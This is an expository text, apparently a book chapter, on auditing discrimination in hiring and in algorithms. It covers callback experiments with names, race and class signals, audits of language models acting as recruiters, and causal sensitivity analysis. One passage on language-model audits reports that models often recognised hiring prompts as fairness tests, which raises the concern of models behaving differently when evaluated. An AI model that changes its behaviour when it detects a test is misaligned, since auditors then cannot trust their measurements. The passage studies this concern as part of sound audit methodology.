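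Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 applications with white names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black names. Applications with white names therefore received about 50% more callbacks, roughly the same advantage as eight extra years of work experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names and from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

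Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. Starting in October 2019, they sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 very large companies, with up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Within 30 days, the companies had contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap of 2.1 percentage points is 9% of the Black contact rate, compared with 50% in the earlier experiment, mainly because these companies contacted a much larger share of applicants overall.

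The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black names, using a method that should wrongly include about one company in 20. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) later graded 97 of the employers by name. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, but the average gap was almost exactly zero, so an audit that pooled all the companies would have found no sex discrimination.

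### What randomising the name settles

In ordinary hiring records, Black and white applicants may differ in ways that the employer saw and the researcher can't see. Randomly assigning names to résumés removes this confounding, because the same résumé sometimes goes out under one kind of name and sometimes under the other. Ignorability, which is doubtful for race in the law school data, holds for the name by design. The researcher also decides who applies, so selection into the data isn't a problem.

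Older experiments sent pairs of actors to job interviews. Critics objected that no two people match in everything an employer might notice, and that the actors knew what the researchers were looking for. Paper applications avoid both problems.

Audits that change the name on an application have narrower limits of their own. Bertrand and Mullainathan measured callbacks, not job offers or salaries, and could not study jobs that people find through friends. Their results apply to people with distinctive names, who are a minority. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, reports that in New York between 1994 and 2012, only 18.9% of Black children received a first name that Black mothers chose more often than white mothers did.

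A larger difficulty comes with the step from names to race. The experiment measures the effect of a name. To call this the effect of perceived race, the researcher has to assume that the name matters in no other way. If Y(n, r) is the employer's response to an applicant with name n whom the employer takes to be of race r, the assumption is that

Y(n, r) = Y(n′, r)

for any two names n and n′ in the experiment. Once the employer has formed a view of the applicant's race, the choice between Emily and Anne, or between Lakisha and Ebony, should make no difference.

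### What else a name signals

Names also suggest social class. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports 151,899 judgements of 1,000 full names by 11,530 people in five surveys. Respondents expected people with white and Asian names to have the most education and income, followed by those with Black names and then those with Hispanic names. In one survey, respondents were told the person's education and still placed Black names in a lower class than white names, though the difference was much smaller when the person had an Ivy League degree.

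Names given mostly by Black mothers can differ in the mothers' education and in how clearly they signal race. Gaddis found that about 92% of the boys named DaQuan and of those named Jabari in the New York birth records had Black mothers, but only 12.8% of the DaQuans' mothers had attended college, compared with 56.8% of the Jabaris'. He also asked 7,881 people which race they associated with various names, and they were less likely to recognise a name as Black if educated Black mothers favoured it. Nia and Jalen, for example, were weaker signals of race than Tanisha and DaShawn.

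Researchers cannot easily separate race from class by choosing names carefully. For example, replacing Tanisha with Nia raises the applicant's apparent class but also leaves more employers unaware that she is Black. Of the 89 name audits that Gaddis found, fewer than one in five had tested how people perceived the names.

A name can also suggest age, because naming fashions change. Kline and colleagues chose names common among people born in the late 1970s and put a high school graduation date on each application, which should have left employers little reason to guess age from the name. Immigrant background is harder to control for. An employer who sees a Hispanic or Asian name may wonder whether the applicant needs a work permit, and Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) acknowledge in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that the names in their audit differ in how foreign they seem.

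Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for an effect of class by comparing names within each race and sex. If employers were responding to class, names from more educated families should have received more callbacks. They found a weak tendency in the opposite direction. Résumés with the name Aisha had a callback rate of 2.2%, compared with 9.6% for Ebony, although the mothers of girls named Aisha were more likely to have finished high school. With about 200 résumés for each woman's name and 70 for each man's, much of the variation between names could be chance. Kline and colleagues had far more applications and detected no differences among first names of the same race and sex.

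These results are good evidence that employers paid little attention to differences among Black names. They don't contradict Gaddis, because Kline and colleagues used only names that belong to one race more than 90% of the time, which excludes most names that signal race weakly. But comparing Black names with each other can't show whether an employer assumes that everyone with a Black name is working-class. This possibility is serious because Crabtree and colleagues found that the class ratings of most white names did not overlap with those of most Black names.

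### A gap of 4 points or 2.5

An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose that employers respond to race and to class as follows:

| | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callbacks if the applicant seems middle-class | 11% | 8.5% | 2.5 points |
| Callbacks if the applicant seems working-class | 6% | 3.5% | 2.5 points |
| Share of employers who think the applicant middle-class | 80% | 50% | |
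| All callbacks | 10% | 6% | 4 points |

The researcher then repeats the experiment with Black names that 80% of employers take to be middle-class. The callback rate for Black names rises to 0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 7.5%, and the gap falls from 4 percentage points to 2.5.

The gap would also fall from 4 points to 2.5 (4 × 5/8) if class made no difference but only five in eight employers recognised the new names as Black. To rule this out, the researcher would need to survey how employers perceive the names.

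If class does explain the 1.5-point fall, one possibility is that employers react to the class associations of particular names, and treat white applicants with working-class names just as badly. A Black applicant called Jabari would then avoid a penalty that one called DaQuan faces. The assumption that names affect employers only through race would be false, and the 1.5 points would be an effect of class that the researcher introduced by choosing certain names.

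Alternatively, employers might infer from the name that the applicant is Black, and from his race that he is probably poor. They would then apply the penalty to every applicant they recognised as Black, whatever his name, unless the résumé contradicted the assumption. The effect of perceived race would be the full 4 points, as with the prosecutor who assumed that a Black suspect was poor, and matching the names on class would remove part of that effect.

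American law seems fairly clear that employers may not turn applicants down because they infer from race that the applicants are poor. Kline and colleagues quote federal guidance that forbids employers to base hiring decisions on racial stereotypes. By that standard, all 4 points count as racial discrimination if employers inferred class from race, but only 2.5 count if they inferred it from the name.

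### What an employer perceives

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that even this account separates race and class too neatly. They defend a thick view, on which perceiving someone's race brings associations that shape how the observer understands everything else. On what they call a thin view, by contrast, perceiving race is just noticing skin colour or ancestry, and any belief about class is a further step. They cite an experiment in which people were more likely to classify the same face as white if the person wore high-status clothes, which suggests that perceived class also affects perceived race.

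They explain the difference with the example of an anthropologist who visits a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who mutters and waves a stick, sometimes with a pointed hat and a warty nose and sometimes without. The movements are identical, but her audience sees a witch casting a spell when the woman has the hat and nose, and a woman talking to herself when she doesn't. The anthropologist therefore can't assume that she has varied only the woman's status as a witch. She needs to know what the hat means to her audience before she can say what she has held constant.

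Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give the example of a prosecutor who reads that two suspects, one Black and one white, were arrested in a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the white suspect's presence there surprising and the Black suspect's unremarkable. Similarly, giving two job applicants the same expensive schooling on their résumés could introduce another difference between them, because the Black applicant may seem more unusual than the white one.

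On this view, researchers can't use statistics to choose between 4 points and 2.5. Besides the moral judgement already described, they need a theory of what race means to employers. Evidence can support or undermine that theory.

The best reply is to report the whole gap without splitting it between race and class. The name caused all 4 points, whatever the employers were thinking, and a researcher who wants to know whether Black-sounding names reduce people's chances of an interview does not need to match names on class. Kline and colleagues take roughly this position when they set out to measure unequal treatment "however motivated". The reply holds only if names affect employers' decisions mainly through race, which is supported by Kline and colleagues' finding that names within a group receive similar treatment. The thick view of race strengthens the case for reporting the whole gap,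 because it treats beliefs about class as part of perceiving race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept the usual conclusions from these two experiments. But as Kohler-Hausmann had argued before, those conclusions also rest on the premise that equal credentials deserve equal treatment. Few people reject this premise when employers favour white names. It is more controversial when employers favour Black names, since someone might argue that a Black applicant with the same record has overcome more. This question now matters in practice because recent audits of language models have found gaps that favour Black names.

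### Language models as recruiters

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 language models to act as hiring managers. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants for real American job postings, and the two profiles in a pair were identical except for a distinctively white or Black name. The model answered "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview. The results for two families of models are typical:

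| Model | Released | Gap in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of white names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No significant gap |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | No significant gap |

The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, had almost the same racial gap as the employers in the experiment by Kline and colleagues. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no significant difference, although two of the nine results were no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The pattern for sex was similar, with GPT-3.5-turbo favouring men by 1.92 points and ten of the 12 later models tested favouring women, by up to 5.8 points.

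Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias after the initial training reversed its direction. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and a single model from 2023 is weak evidence about a whole generation of models. They also conclude that a gap in either direction fails a basic requirement of equal treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend this premise.

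Vohra and Ravikiran found little difference in how models treated the groups. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated single applications on a five-point scale, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applicants in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black names 0.2 percentage points less often than white names, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to 0.2, so it could be due to chance. Ratings were 0.047 points higher for Black names on the five-point scale.

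Earlier audits had produced a wider range of results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises several of them. In one, models gave worse advice when a name suggested a woman or a member of a racial minority, and the worst when it suggested a Black woman. In another, hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, but the result depended on the prompt. In a third, which used more than 750,000 prompts about hiring and salaries, the models favoured white women's names.

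### Why the audits disagree

Some of the conflicting findings come from different models. In the results from Gao and colleagues, the variation between models is larger than the average gap among employers, so we can infer little about one model from an audit of another.

Averaging may explain more of the difference between the two studies. Vohra and Ravikiran report one average for their five models. One of these, Qwen3.5-397B, favoured Black names by 1.04 points in the audit by Gao and colleagues. If it did so again and the other four had no gap, the average would be about 0.2 points in favour of Black names, roughly the upper limit of Vohra and Ravikiran's interval. So the two studies don't clearly conflict, at least over hiring decisions. They also used different names and applications, and Vohra and Ravikiran had only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision.

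The way applicants are presented can also affect an audit's result. Vohra and Ravikiran checked an earlier finding about charitable aid, in which the same models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. They did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or triage, but a candidate's place in the list did affect the ranking. Being listed first helped about twice as much as the largest effect of race or sex on the same outcome, although that difference could be due to chance. An audit that always listed the white applicant first would have reported a racial gap caused by the order.

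Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a mistake of this kind themselves. When they reworded the instructions, they seemed to find a gap of 0.32 against Black names, but the Black names in that part of the study were attached to weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the gap was 0.01. Randomisation protects an audit only if it also holds within every subset that the auditor analyses.

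Models may also detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four identical applications under names of different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. The models also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may not reflect a concealed racial preference. Because a tie is the right answer for identical candidates, the result doesn't show what the models would do in ordinary use. A more informative test mixed names with applications of varying quality. Few models then mentioned unprompted that it was a test, and still no racial gap appeared.

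Finally, a model's yes-or-no decision may be the wrong thing to measure, because many recruiters use models to summarise applications but make the decision themselves. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compares nearly a million summaries that models wrote of 1,073 invented résumés under different names. The bias came mainly from how the models evaluated the applicants, and less from the facts they reported. A recruiter who reads a less favourable description of the same career might reject the applicant even if the model would have accepted them when asked to decide.

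### Why a model is easier to test than an employer

An employer who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, so researchers send each employer different résumés and compare averages. They never see how one employer would have treated the same application under both names.

A language model that keeps no memory between requests can judge the same application twice, under two different names. Gao and colleagues set their models to give the most probable answer each time, so they could compare the decisions within each pair. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted the application with the white name and rejected the one with the Black name in 953 pairs, and did the reverse in 443. The difference between these counts produces the average gap of 2.12 points, but changing the name changed the decision in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8% of the total. Counterfactual fairness requires this kind of individual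 information, which an experiment on people can't provide.

The 5.8% may not all be due to race, since swapping one white name for another might also change some decisions. An auditor can measure this effect by running the same application under many names from the same group. Tests on this scale cost little and take up no recruiter's time. But their results apply only to one version of a model with one set of instructions, and a company may change either without telling anyone.

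Names are also only one signal of group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone, and that the prose of a résumé can reveal the writer's group even with the name removed. If a model infers race from the prose, changing the name may make little difference, and the audit will understate the effect of race.

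### Differences that identical applications leave out

A name audit gives the imaginary Black and white applicants the same qualifications. Real Black and white applicants may differ in their qualifications, and a disparity that arises from those differences can't appear in the results.

In their Boston and Chicago experiment, for example, Bertrand and Mullainathan also assigned addresses at random, and found that employers were more likely to call back applicants from richer, better-educated or whiter neighbourhoods. This helped Black and white names about equally, so it contributed nothing to the 3.2-point gap between them. Outside the experiment, Black applicants are less likely to live in such neighbourhoods, so they lose callbacks because of their address as well as their name. The audit measures only the loss caused by the name.

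A name audit of a computer program can miss the entire racial gap in acceptance rates. Suppose a screening program never reads names and accepts exactly those applicants who have a college degree. If 60% of the white applicants and 40% of the Black applicants have one, the program accepts white applicants at a rate 20 points higher, but a name audit finds a gap of zero. The tax program that scored Bob's risk of fraud from his income would pass a name audit for the same reason, although it failed the test of counterfactual fairness.

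Whether the 20 points are unfair depends on whether the job requires a degree and on why fewer Black applicants have one. To investigate that, the auditor has to use the records of real applicants, where nobody assigned anything at random.

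## Auditing when the causal graph is uncertain

An auditor who works from the records of real applicants needs a causal graph but can seldom be sure it is correct. One response is *sensitivity analysis*, which calculates how much a result would change if an assumption failed to a stated degree. The method goes back to the 1950s, when Jerome Cornfield and others asked how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away the link between smoking and lung cancer. Fairness researchers have since produced several versions, each of which relaxes some of the auditor's assumptions and keeps the rest.

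### Hidden causes of two features

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, returned to the law school data. In their graph, race influences college grades and LSAT scores, and grades influence LSAT scores. Model A assumes that the noise in grades is unrelated to the noise in scores. Model B has the same arrows but lets the two noise terms be correlated, as they would be if a hidden cause affected both. The analysis has five steps:

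1. Fit Model A, and subtract from each student's grades and score the parts that it predicts.
2. Train a predictor of first-year law grades on the remainders alone. It is counterfactually fair if Model A is right.
3. Choose a correlation between the noise terms and fit Model B with it.
4. Use Model B to calculate the grades and score each student would have had in the other racial group.
5. Subtract Model A's predictions from these new values, run the predictor on the remainders, and square the difference from the student's original prediction. The average over all students is the predictor's *counterfactual unfairness*.

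Repeating steps 3 to 5 with other correlations produces a curve, and an expert then judges which correlations are plausible.

On the law school data, unfairness rose as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, stayed roughly level between 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again near 1. It was always lower than the unfairness of two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that did not. The pattern was similar in a 2014 survey of British health service staff, where a computer searched for the most damaging combination of three correlations.

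The comparison with ordinary predictors is weaker than it looks, because Kilbertus and colleagues did not run those predictors through Model B. They scored each one by how much its predictions differed from the fair predictor's, so any difference counted as unfairness.

There is also reason to doubt that the curve measures confounding at all. Suppose group 1 averages 10 points more than group 0 in grades and 6 points more on the test. Within each group, each extra point in grades goes with half a point more on the test. Under Model A, being in group 1 adds 5 points to a test score through grades and 1 point directly. In an extreme Model B, grades have no effect on the test, a hidden cause explains the pattern within groups, and being in group 1 adds all 6 points directly. Under both models, someone in group 0 with 70 in grades and 60 on the test would have had 80 and 66 in group 1.

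The correlation changes how the effect divides between paths, but basic counterfactual fairness counts every path. The same holds for curved relationships if the equations are flexible enough. Much of the measured unfairness therefore probably comes from the fitting procedure, which penalises large weights. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the initial rise and numerical instability caused the final one.

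The correlation would matter to an auditor who accepts some causal paths and rejects others. A hidden cause of both race and grades, such as family wealth, would matter to any auditor, but both models exclude it by treating race as unrelated to the noise.

### Hidden causes of the protected attribute

*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) keeps the arrows of the standard fairness model and adds hidden causes that the attribute shares with the outcome, the mediators or the confounders. In the paper's example of prison sentences, these might be a defendant's family background, housing or birthplace.

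A number called Γ limits how strong the hidden causes can be. In the simplest version, knowing a hidden trait can multiply or divide the odds that someone belongs to a group by at most Γ. If the group is half the population, Γ = 2 means the trait can raise a person's chance of belonging to it to at most two-thirds or lower it to no less than one-third. Γ = 1 means there is no hidden cause.

The lender who approved everyone with a steady job is an example of this. Steady jobs were held by 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, and the question was how much group membership affected employment.

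| Γ | Smallest possible effect | Largest possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 9 | −0.22 | 0.67 |
| No limit | −0.30 | 0.70 |

The auditor could report that group membership raises employment unless some hidden trait changes the odds of belonging to a group at least threefold. This is more informative than either 0.40 or the full range, and a critic can dispute it by naming such a trait. This is easy for race, because the race of a child's parents changes the odds that the child is Black far more than threefold and also influenced the family's wealth and neighbourhood. To allow for this, an auditor would have to set Γ so high that the range would be too wide to be very informative.

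Schröder and colleagues suggest choosing Γ from expert knowledge or from rules of thumb based on the data. They also train a neural network to keep the worst-case value of each effect within a chosen limit. Their three kinds of hidden cause don't include one shared by a mediator and the outcome, such as state of residence in Kruskal's objection about Berkeley. Their method also keeps the sorting of variables into confounders and mediators fixed, so raising Γ does not correct the error if the auditor has wrongly listed a mediator as a confounder.

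### Fairness under several graphs

Another approach, proposed in 2017 by Chris Russell and three colleagues, is to train a predictor to be approximately fair under several hand-drawn causal models at once. The fairness is only approximate because the models can impose conflicting requirements. In the case of Bob the taxpayer, if being a local adds 0.2 to income, a fair program must treat a local with an income of 0.9 and an immigrant with an income of 0.7 alike. If nationality has no effect on income, it must treat a local and an immigrant with the same income alike. In practice, only a program that ignored income would satisfy both requirements exactly. The method also protects against a mistake in one model only if another model in the set corrects it.

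Valério and colleagues use an algorithm to produce the graphs instead. They resample the data 100 times, run causal discovery on each sample, and list every graph in the resulting equivalence classes. They then calculate each person's counterfactual under every graph and report a range. They measure how much the graphs disagree using *entropy*. An arrow that appears in half of the graphs scores 1, one that appears in 90% scores 0.47, and one that appears in all of them scores 0. The collection's entropy is the average of these scores across arrows.

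They tried this on simulated data with a protected attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂, which a program used to accept or reject people. The last column gives the share of rejected members of one group whom the program would have accepted in the other group, with a 95% interval:

| What the auditor assumes | Graphs | Entropy | Rejections that would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 327 | 0.77 | 21% (0% to 68%) |
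| A comes before both features | 109 | 0.37 | 60% (50% to 71%) |
| No arrow runs from A to X₁ | 209 | 0.54 | 0.3% (0% to 5%) |

The data are the same in every row, so the extra certainty in the lower two rows comes from the assumptions. The numbers of graphs suggest how. They fit a situation in which 91 of the 100 samples produced the same three equivalent graphs:

- A → X₁ → X₂
- A ← X₁ ← X₂
- A ← X₁ → X₂

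A affects other variables only in the top graph. Without assumptions, about a third of the graphs therefore give an answer near 60%, and most of the others give zero. The average is 21%, but almost none of the graphs give an answer close to that. Assuming that A comes first leaves only the top graph, while forbidding an arrow from A to X₁ removes that graph and keeps the other two. In this simulation A did come first, so an auditor who forbade the arrow would have been confident in a wrong answer.

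Valério and colleagues used the Broward County records to train programs to predict reoffending without using race. They assumed that race, age and sex come before the other variables and are unconnected with each other. Under these assumptions, 28.8% of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend by one program would have received the opposite prediction if they had been African-American (95% interval: 28.8% to 28.8%).

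This precision is misleading. When Valério and colleagues added the assumption about order, the entropy of the part of the graph below race rose from 0.26 to 0.33, so it became less certain what race affects even as the verdict became more certain. This is probably because the total effect of a root on any feature is close to the raw gap between the groups, whichever route the effect takes through the graph. The interval covers uncertainty about the routes, but not about whether race is a root or about hidden causes, which the method rules out.

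Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) obtained the general result in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*. If the attribute has no causes in the graph, developers who don't know the whole graph can build a counterfactually fair predictor as if they did. Without hidden common causes, any feature associated with such an attribute must be one of its effects, so developers only have to check which features are associated with it. Zuo and colleagues also assume that people were not selected into the data, because discovery algorithms work badly under selection. The law school and census data both violate that assumption.

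### Graphs of groups of variables

Discovery algorithms make more mistakes as the number of variables grows, because they need more tests of independence. Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, reduces the number of tests by drawing arrows between groups of variables. In a hiring example, gender and nationality form one group, two medical results form another, and two tests of physical strength form a third. This method doesn't require knowing how the variables within a group affect each other.

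The resulting graph usually leaves the direction of some arrows unknown, so the method lists the sets of variables that an auditor might have to adjust for. It estimates the program's unfairness with each set and trains the program to reduce the largest estimate. The goal is also weaker than counterfactual fairness, because it requires only that the distribution of predictions stay the same when an intervention changes everyone's attribute and fixes the features that the auditor accepts, such as physical strength.

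On a German dataset of loan applicants, the method reduced measured unfairness from 0.173 to 0.065 with almost no loss of accuracy. On the Adult census dataset, it reduced unfairness from 0.030 to 0.014, with a larger loss of accuracy. The true graph is unknown for both datasets, so Chikahara measured unfairness with graphs that earlier papers had assumed. The results therefore show that the method works if those graphs are right, although it was designed for use when the graph is unknown. The method still assumes that there are no hidden common causes, and the user has to group the variables so that no loops arise.

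### Parity measures depend on assumptions too

An auditor might respond to these difficulties by giving up causal graphs and comparing rates between groups. *The Fragility of Fairness* examines what that would achieve on 14 standard datasets. The researchers looked for three defects:

- **Substitute outcomes.** An employer wants to predict how good an employee will be but has only performance reviews, which may be biased. This affected 69% of the datasets.
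- **Selection.** A bank knows whether people repaid only if it lent to them. This affected 85%.
- **The institution's other policies.** A bank that charges one group higher interest makes its members more likely to default, and they then look like worse risks. This also affected 85%.

Every dataset had at least one of these defects, and about 60% had all three.

A few wrong records can hide a large difference in how well a program detects reoffenders in two groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, 100 of them recorded as reoffenders, and the program flagged 50 of those 100. It appears to work equally well in both groups. Now suppose that 5% of the records in each group are wrong. In the first group, the 50 recorded reoffenders whom the program missed had not reoffended, so it detected all the real ones. In the second, 50 people whom the program did not flag reoffended without being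 caught, so it detected 50 out of 150, or 33%.

The worst case in the actual data was just as bad. The researchers took a program trained on the Adult dataset to satisfy equalized odds, and allowed up to 5% of the outcomes to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. The gap between groups could then reach the measure's maximum. This is an upper bound, and real errors are unlikely to fall in the most damaging places, but an auditor who reports a gap of zero assumes that they don't.

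Demographic parity was the most robust measure, partly because it does not use outcomes. Measures that compare outcomes among people with the same prediction were the most fragile.

The researchers warn that sensitivity analysis can itself create "a false sense of security". In their COMPAS analysis, assuming that errors in recording reoffences depend on nothing else about the defendant was enough to fix one error rate at a single value. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others one at a time, so that the auditor can see which one produces the result.

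### What legally required audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144, the best-known legal requirement for a fairness audit, does not use causal graphs. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers who use automated tools to screen job applicants or employees up for promotion. An independent auditor must calculate an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The employer must publish the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio. American federal agencies have long used four-fifths as a rule of thumb.

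Berkeley's overall figures for 1973 give women an impact ratio of about 0.78, just under four-fifths. In department A, men have the lower acceptance rate, and their impact ratio is 62/82, or 0.76. The law does not require an explanation of either number. The screening program that accepted only people with degrees would have a ratio of 0.67 for Black applicants whether or not the job required a degree. A program that rejected Black applicants because of their race would have the same ratio if its acceptance rates were the same.

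An impact ratio is easy to check, and two auditors with the same file should get the same answer. It is a form of demographic parity, so it shares that measure's resistance to errors in outcomes. Its weak point is the choice of whom to include in the file. *The Fragility of Fairness* gives the example of a firm where women know not to apply. If 100 men apply and the firm selects 50, and ten women apply and it selects five, both selection rates are 50% and the impact ratio is a perfect 1.

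### Automatic reports and compliance rulings

Some researchers have begun to automate causal audits, which would make them almost as easy to run as an impact ratio is to calculate. Berarducci and colleagues built FairMind, a program that lets the user upload a dataset and say which variables are confounders and which are mediators. FairMind calculates the effects, and a language model turns the numbers into a report for readers without statistical training.

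FairMind sensibly separates the arithmetic from the writing, since a language model got the total effect wrong when Berarducci and colleagues gave it the raw records of 395 students. But the model in FairMind receives only the calculated results and is instructed to use nothing else, so it is unlikely to catch mistakes in the user's labels. Those labels determined whether the census gap between men and women was mostly direct or 97% spurious. The program also gives a single value for each effect, without a range showing how much hidden causes could change it.

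Averages in such reports can also mislead. Berarducci and colleagues compared two racial groups with three others in the census file, making six pairs. The total effects ranged from −12.6 to 9.5 percentage points but averaged 0.6 points. They warn readers to look at the individual pairs.

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, go further and propose a system that produces rulings. A bank would publish a causal graph in advance and mark each path as allowed or forbidden. For every decision, it would store a signed, tamper-evident record linked to that version of the graph. The audit would then calculate a *causal harm rate*, the share of people whose decision would change if their sex changed along forbidden paths only. A rate above 5% would mean the bank had not complied.

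Publishing the graph in advance has a real advantage. A bank accused of discrimination couldn't invent a new explanation afterwards, for instance that its program had really responded to education. The record can't show that the graph is correct, however. Kareem and Çeliktaş tested this with 10,000 simulated loan applicants and a direct penalty for women:

| Graph used for the audit | Causal harm rate | Ruling |
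|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43.0% | Does not comply |
| With an unnecessary extra arrow | 44.5% | Does not comply |
| Without the arrow from sex to the decision | 1.2% | Complies |

A bank that discriminated directly could pass the audit by leaving one arrow out of its causal graph, even with tamper-proof records. Kareem and Çeliktaş also varied the strength of a hidden confounder and found that the harm rate stayed well above 5%, but that analysis used the correct graph, so it does not show the effect of a missing arrow. They recommend careful modelling and expert review. In their study, two experts agreed fairly well on which arrows to draw and somewhat less well on which paths to allow.

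Their other results warrant caution. They report a harm rate of 20.4% in the German loan data, compared with a parity gap of 8.7 percentage points, and conclude that parity measures understate harm. But they assumed that sex had a forbidden direct effect in these data, so the higher figure cannot confirm that it did. In another simulation, they report a 38.6% rate of discrimination against women through age, although sex does not influence age in their published equations.

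Kareem and Çeliktaş present the system as a way to help institutions meet the documentation duties in the European Union's AI Act, but note that it is not legal advice. Unlike an impact ratio, which measures a difference without explaining it, a compliance ruling would include an explanation that holds only if the institution's own graph is correct.

### Allowing "unresolved" as a verdict

Zanna and colleagues propose a Causal Card so that managers and regulators who receive a result from analysts also see the conditions it depends on. The card records the claim under review, the graphs considered, the main assumptions and omissions, how far the result changes under plausible alternatives, the status of the claim ("stable", "assumption-sensitive" or "unresolved"), and what the institution decided to do.

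The status applies to a particular claim rather than a whole graph, since the same graph may support a claim about sex well and a claim about race poorly. Zanna and colleagues assign the status "assumption-sensitive / unresolved" for the Adult dataset, where three algorithms disagreed, and advise against saying either that a discriminatory path exists or that none does. They add that an institution should never present a failure to find unfairness as certification of fairness.

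When a verdict is unresolved and the possible harm is serious, Zanna and colleagues think the uncertainty may justify extra precautions, such as restricting a program's use or monitoring it. They also recognize that institutions could abuse the unresolved category by playing down uncertainty when they want a program approved and stressing it when they want to delay a repair.

The paper acknowledges two gaps in its proposal. It does not test whether anyone would read or use the cards as intended, and it gives no rule for deciding which alternative graphs are plausible enough to include. As more alternatives are included, the share of claims that look stable falls from almost all to almost none. The lender's result, for example, would be stable up to Γ = 2 and assumption-sensitive at Γ = 3.

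### The case for stating assumptions

In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) defend causal models against critics, arguing that auditors who avoid causal graphs still rely on causal beliefs. Comparing men and women within Berkeley's departments makes sense only because departments influence admission. Bickel and his co-authors drew no graph, but they wrote that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded fields, which is a causal claim about why women applied where they did.

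On this view, a graph makes existing assumptions visible without adding new ones. FairMind's second analysis of the census data supports the argument. It lists relationship status as a confounder, which a reader can see and object to. The same mistake would have been much harder to notice if an analyst had included relationship status as one of many controls in an ordinary regression.

The reply works best for arrows and lists of variables, which people can discuss without much training. It is weaker for the equations and the noise, which, as Loftus and colleagues concede, even experiments can't fully test. Critics can object to a published equation but might have no evidence against it. Loftus and colleagues accept this limitation because they think fairness to individuals, as opposed to groups, can't be defined without counterfactuals that depend on such equations.

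Stating an assumption also helps only if someone examines it. Hu's worry about experts applies here, because a job applicant who reads that a tool "complies" is unlikely to check the causal graph for a missing arrow. Local Law 144 avoids this problem by requiring a number that needs little interpretation. An auditor could publish the impact ratio first, then any causal explanation with the assumptions that would overturn it.

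### Doubts that no parameter covers

Sensitivity analysis uses Γ to measure how strongly a hidden trait is related to race, but only after the auditor has decided what the race variable stands for. In the example of Nora's mortgage, the effect of her ethnicity was 4 points if it changed when she applied and 14 if it changed at birth. Nothing about the officer, the college or the schools was uncertain in that example, so the two figures are different effects rather than approximations of each other.

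Kasirzadeh and Smart list further choices of this kind, including how to decide whether a counterfactual is true. Some philosophers would consider the possible world most similar to ours in which Nora is not Latina, while an auditor would use a causal model. They ask whether a claim that is true by one method is also true by the other. They also ask what justifies changing a person's race in a comparison while keeping almost everything else about them fixed. A world in which Nora is not Latina but has the same schools, neighbourhood and income resembles ours in many details, but it may be a poor guide to how race affects people's lives.

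An auditor can report a separate result for each definition of race, just as for each graph. But resampling the data can't show how often a definition is correct, and experts can't put a numerical bound on how far one definition is from another. The same limits apply to choosing which causal paths are permissible. People who disagree about whether a university should answer for what schoolteachers did would still disagree if they knew the exact size of every effect.

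Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection also applies to hidden causes. Suppose a lender refuses everyone from one neighbourhood and the auditor has no addresses. If neighbourhood is separate from race, it may be a hidden common cause, and the auditor can allow for it by raising Γ, which widens the range of estimates. If living there is part of what race means in that city, there is no confounder to allow for, and the wider range would treat part of the effect of race as a possible error.
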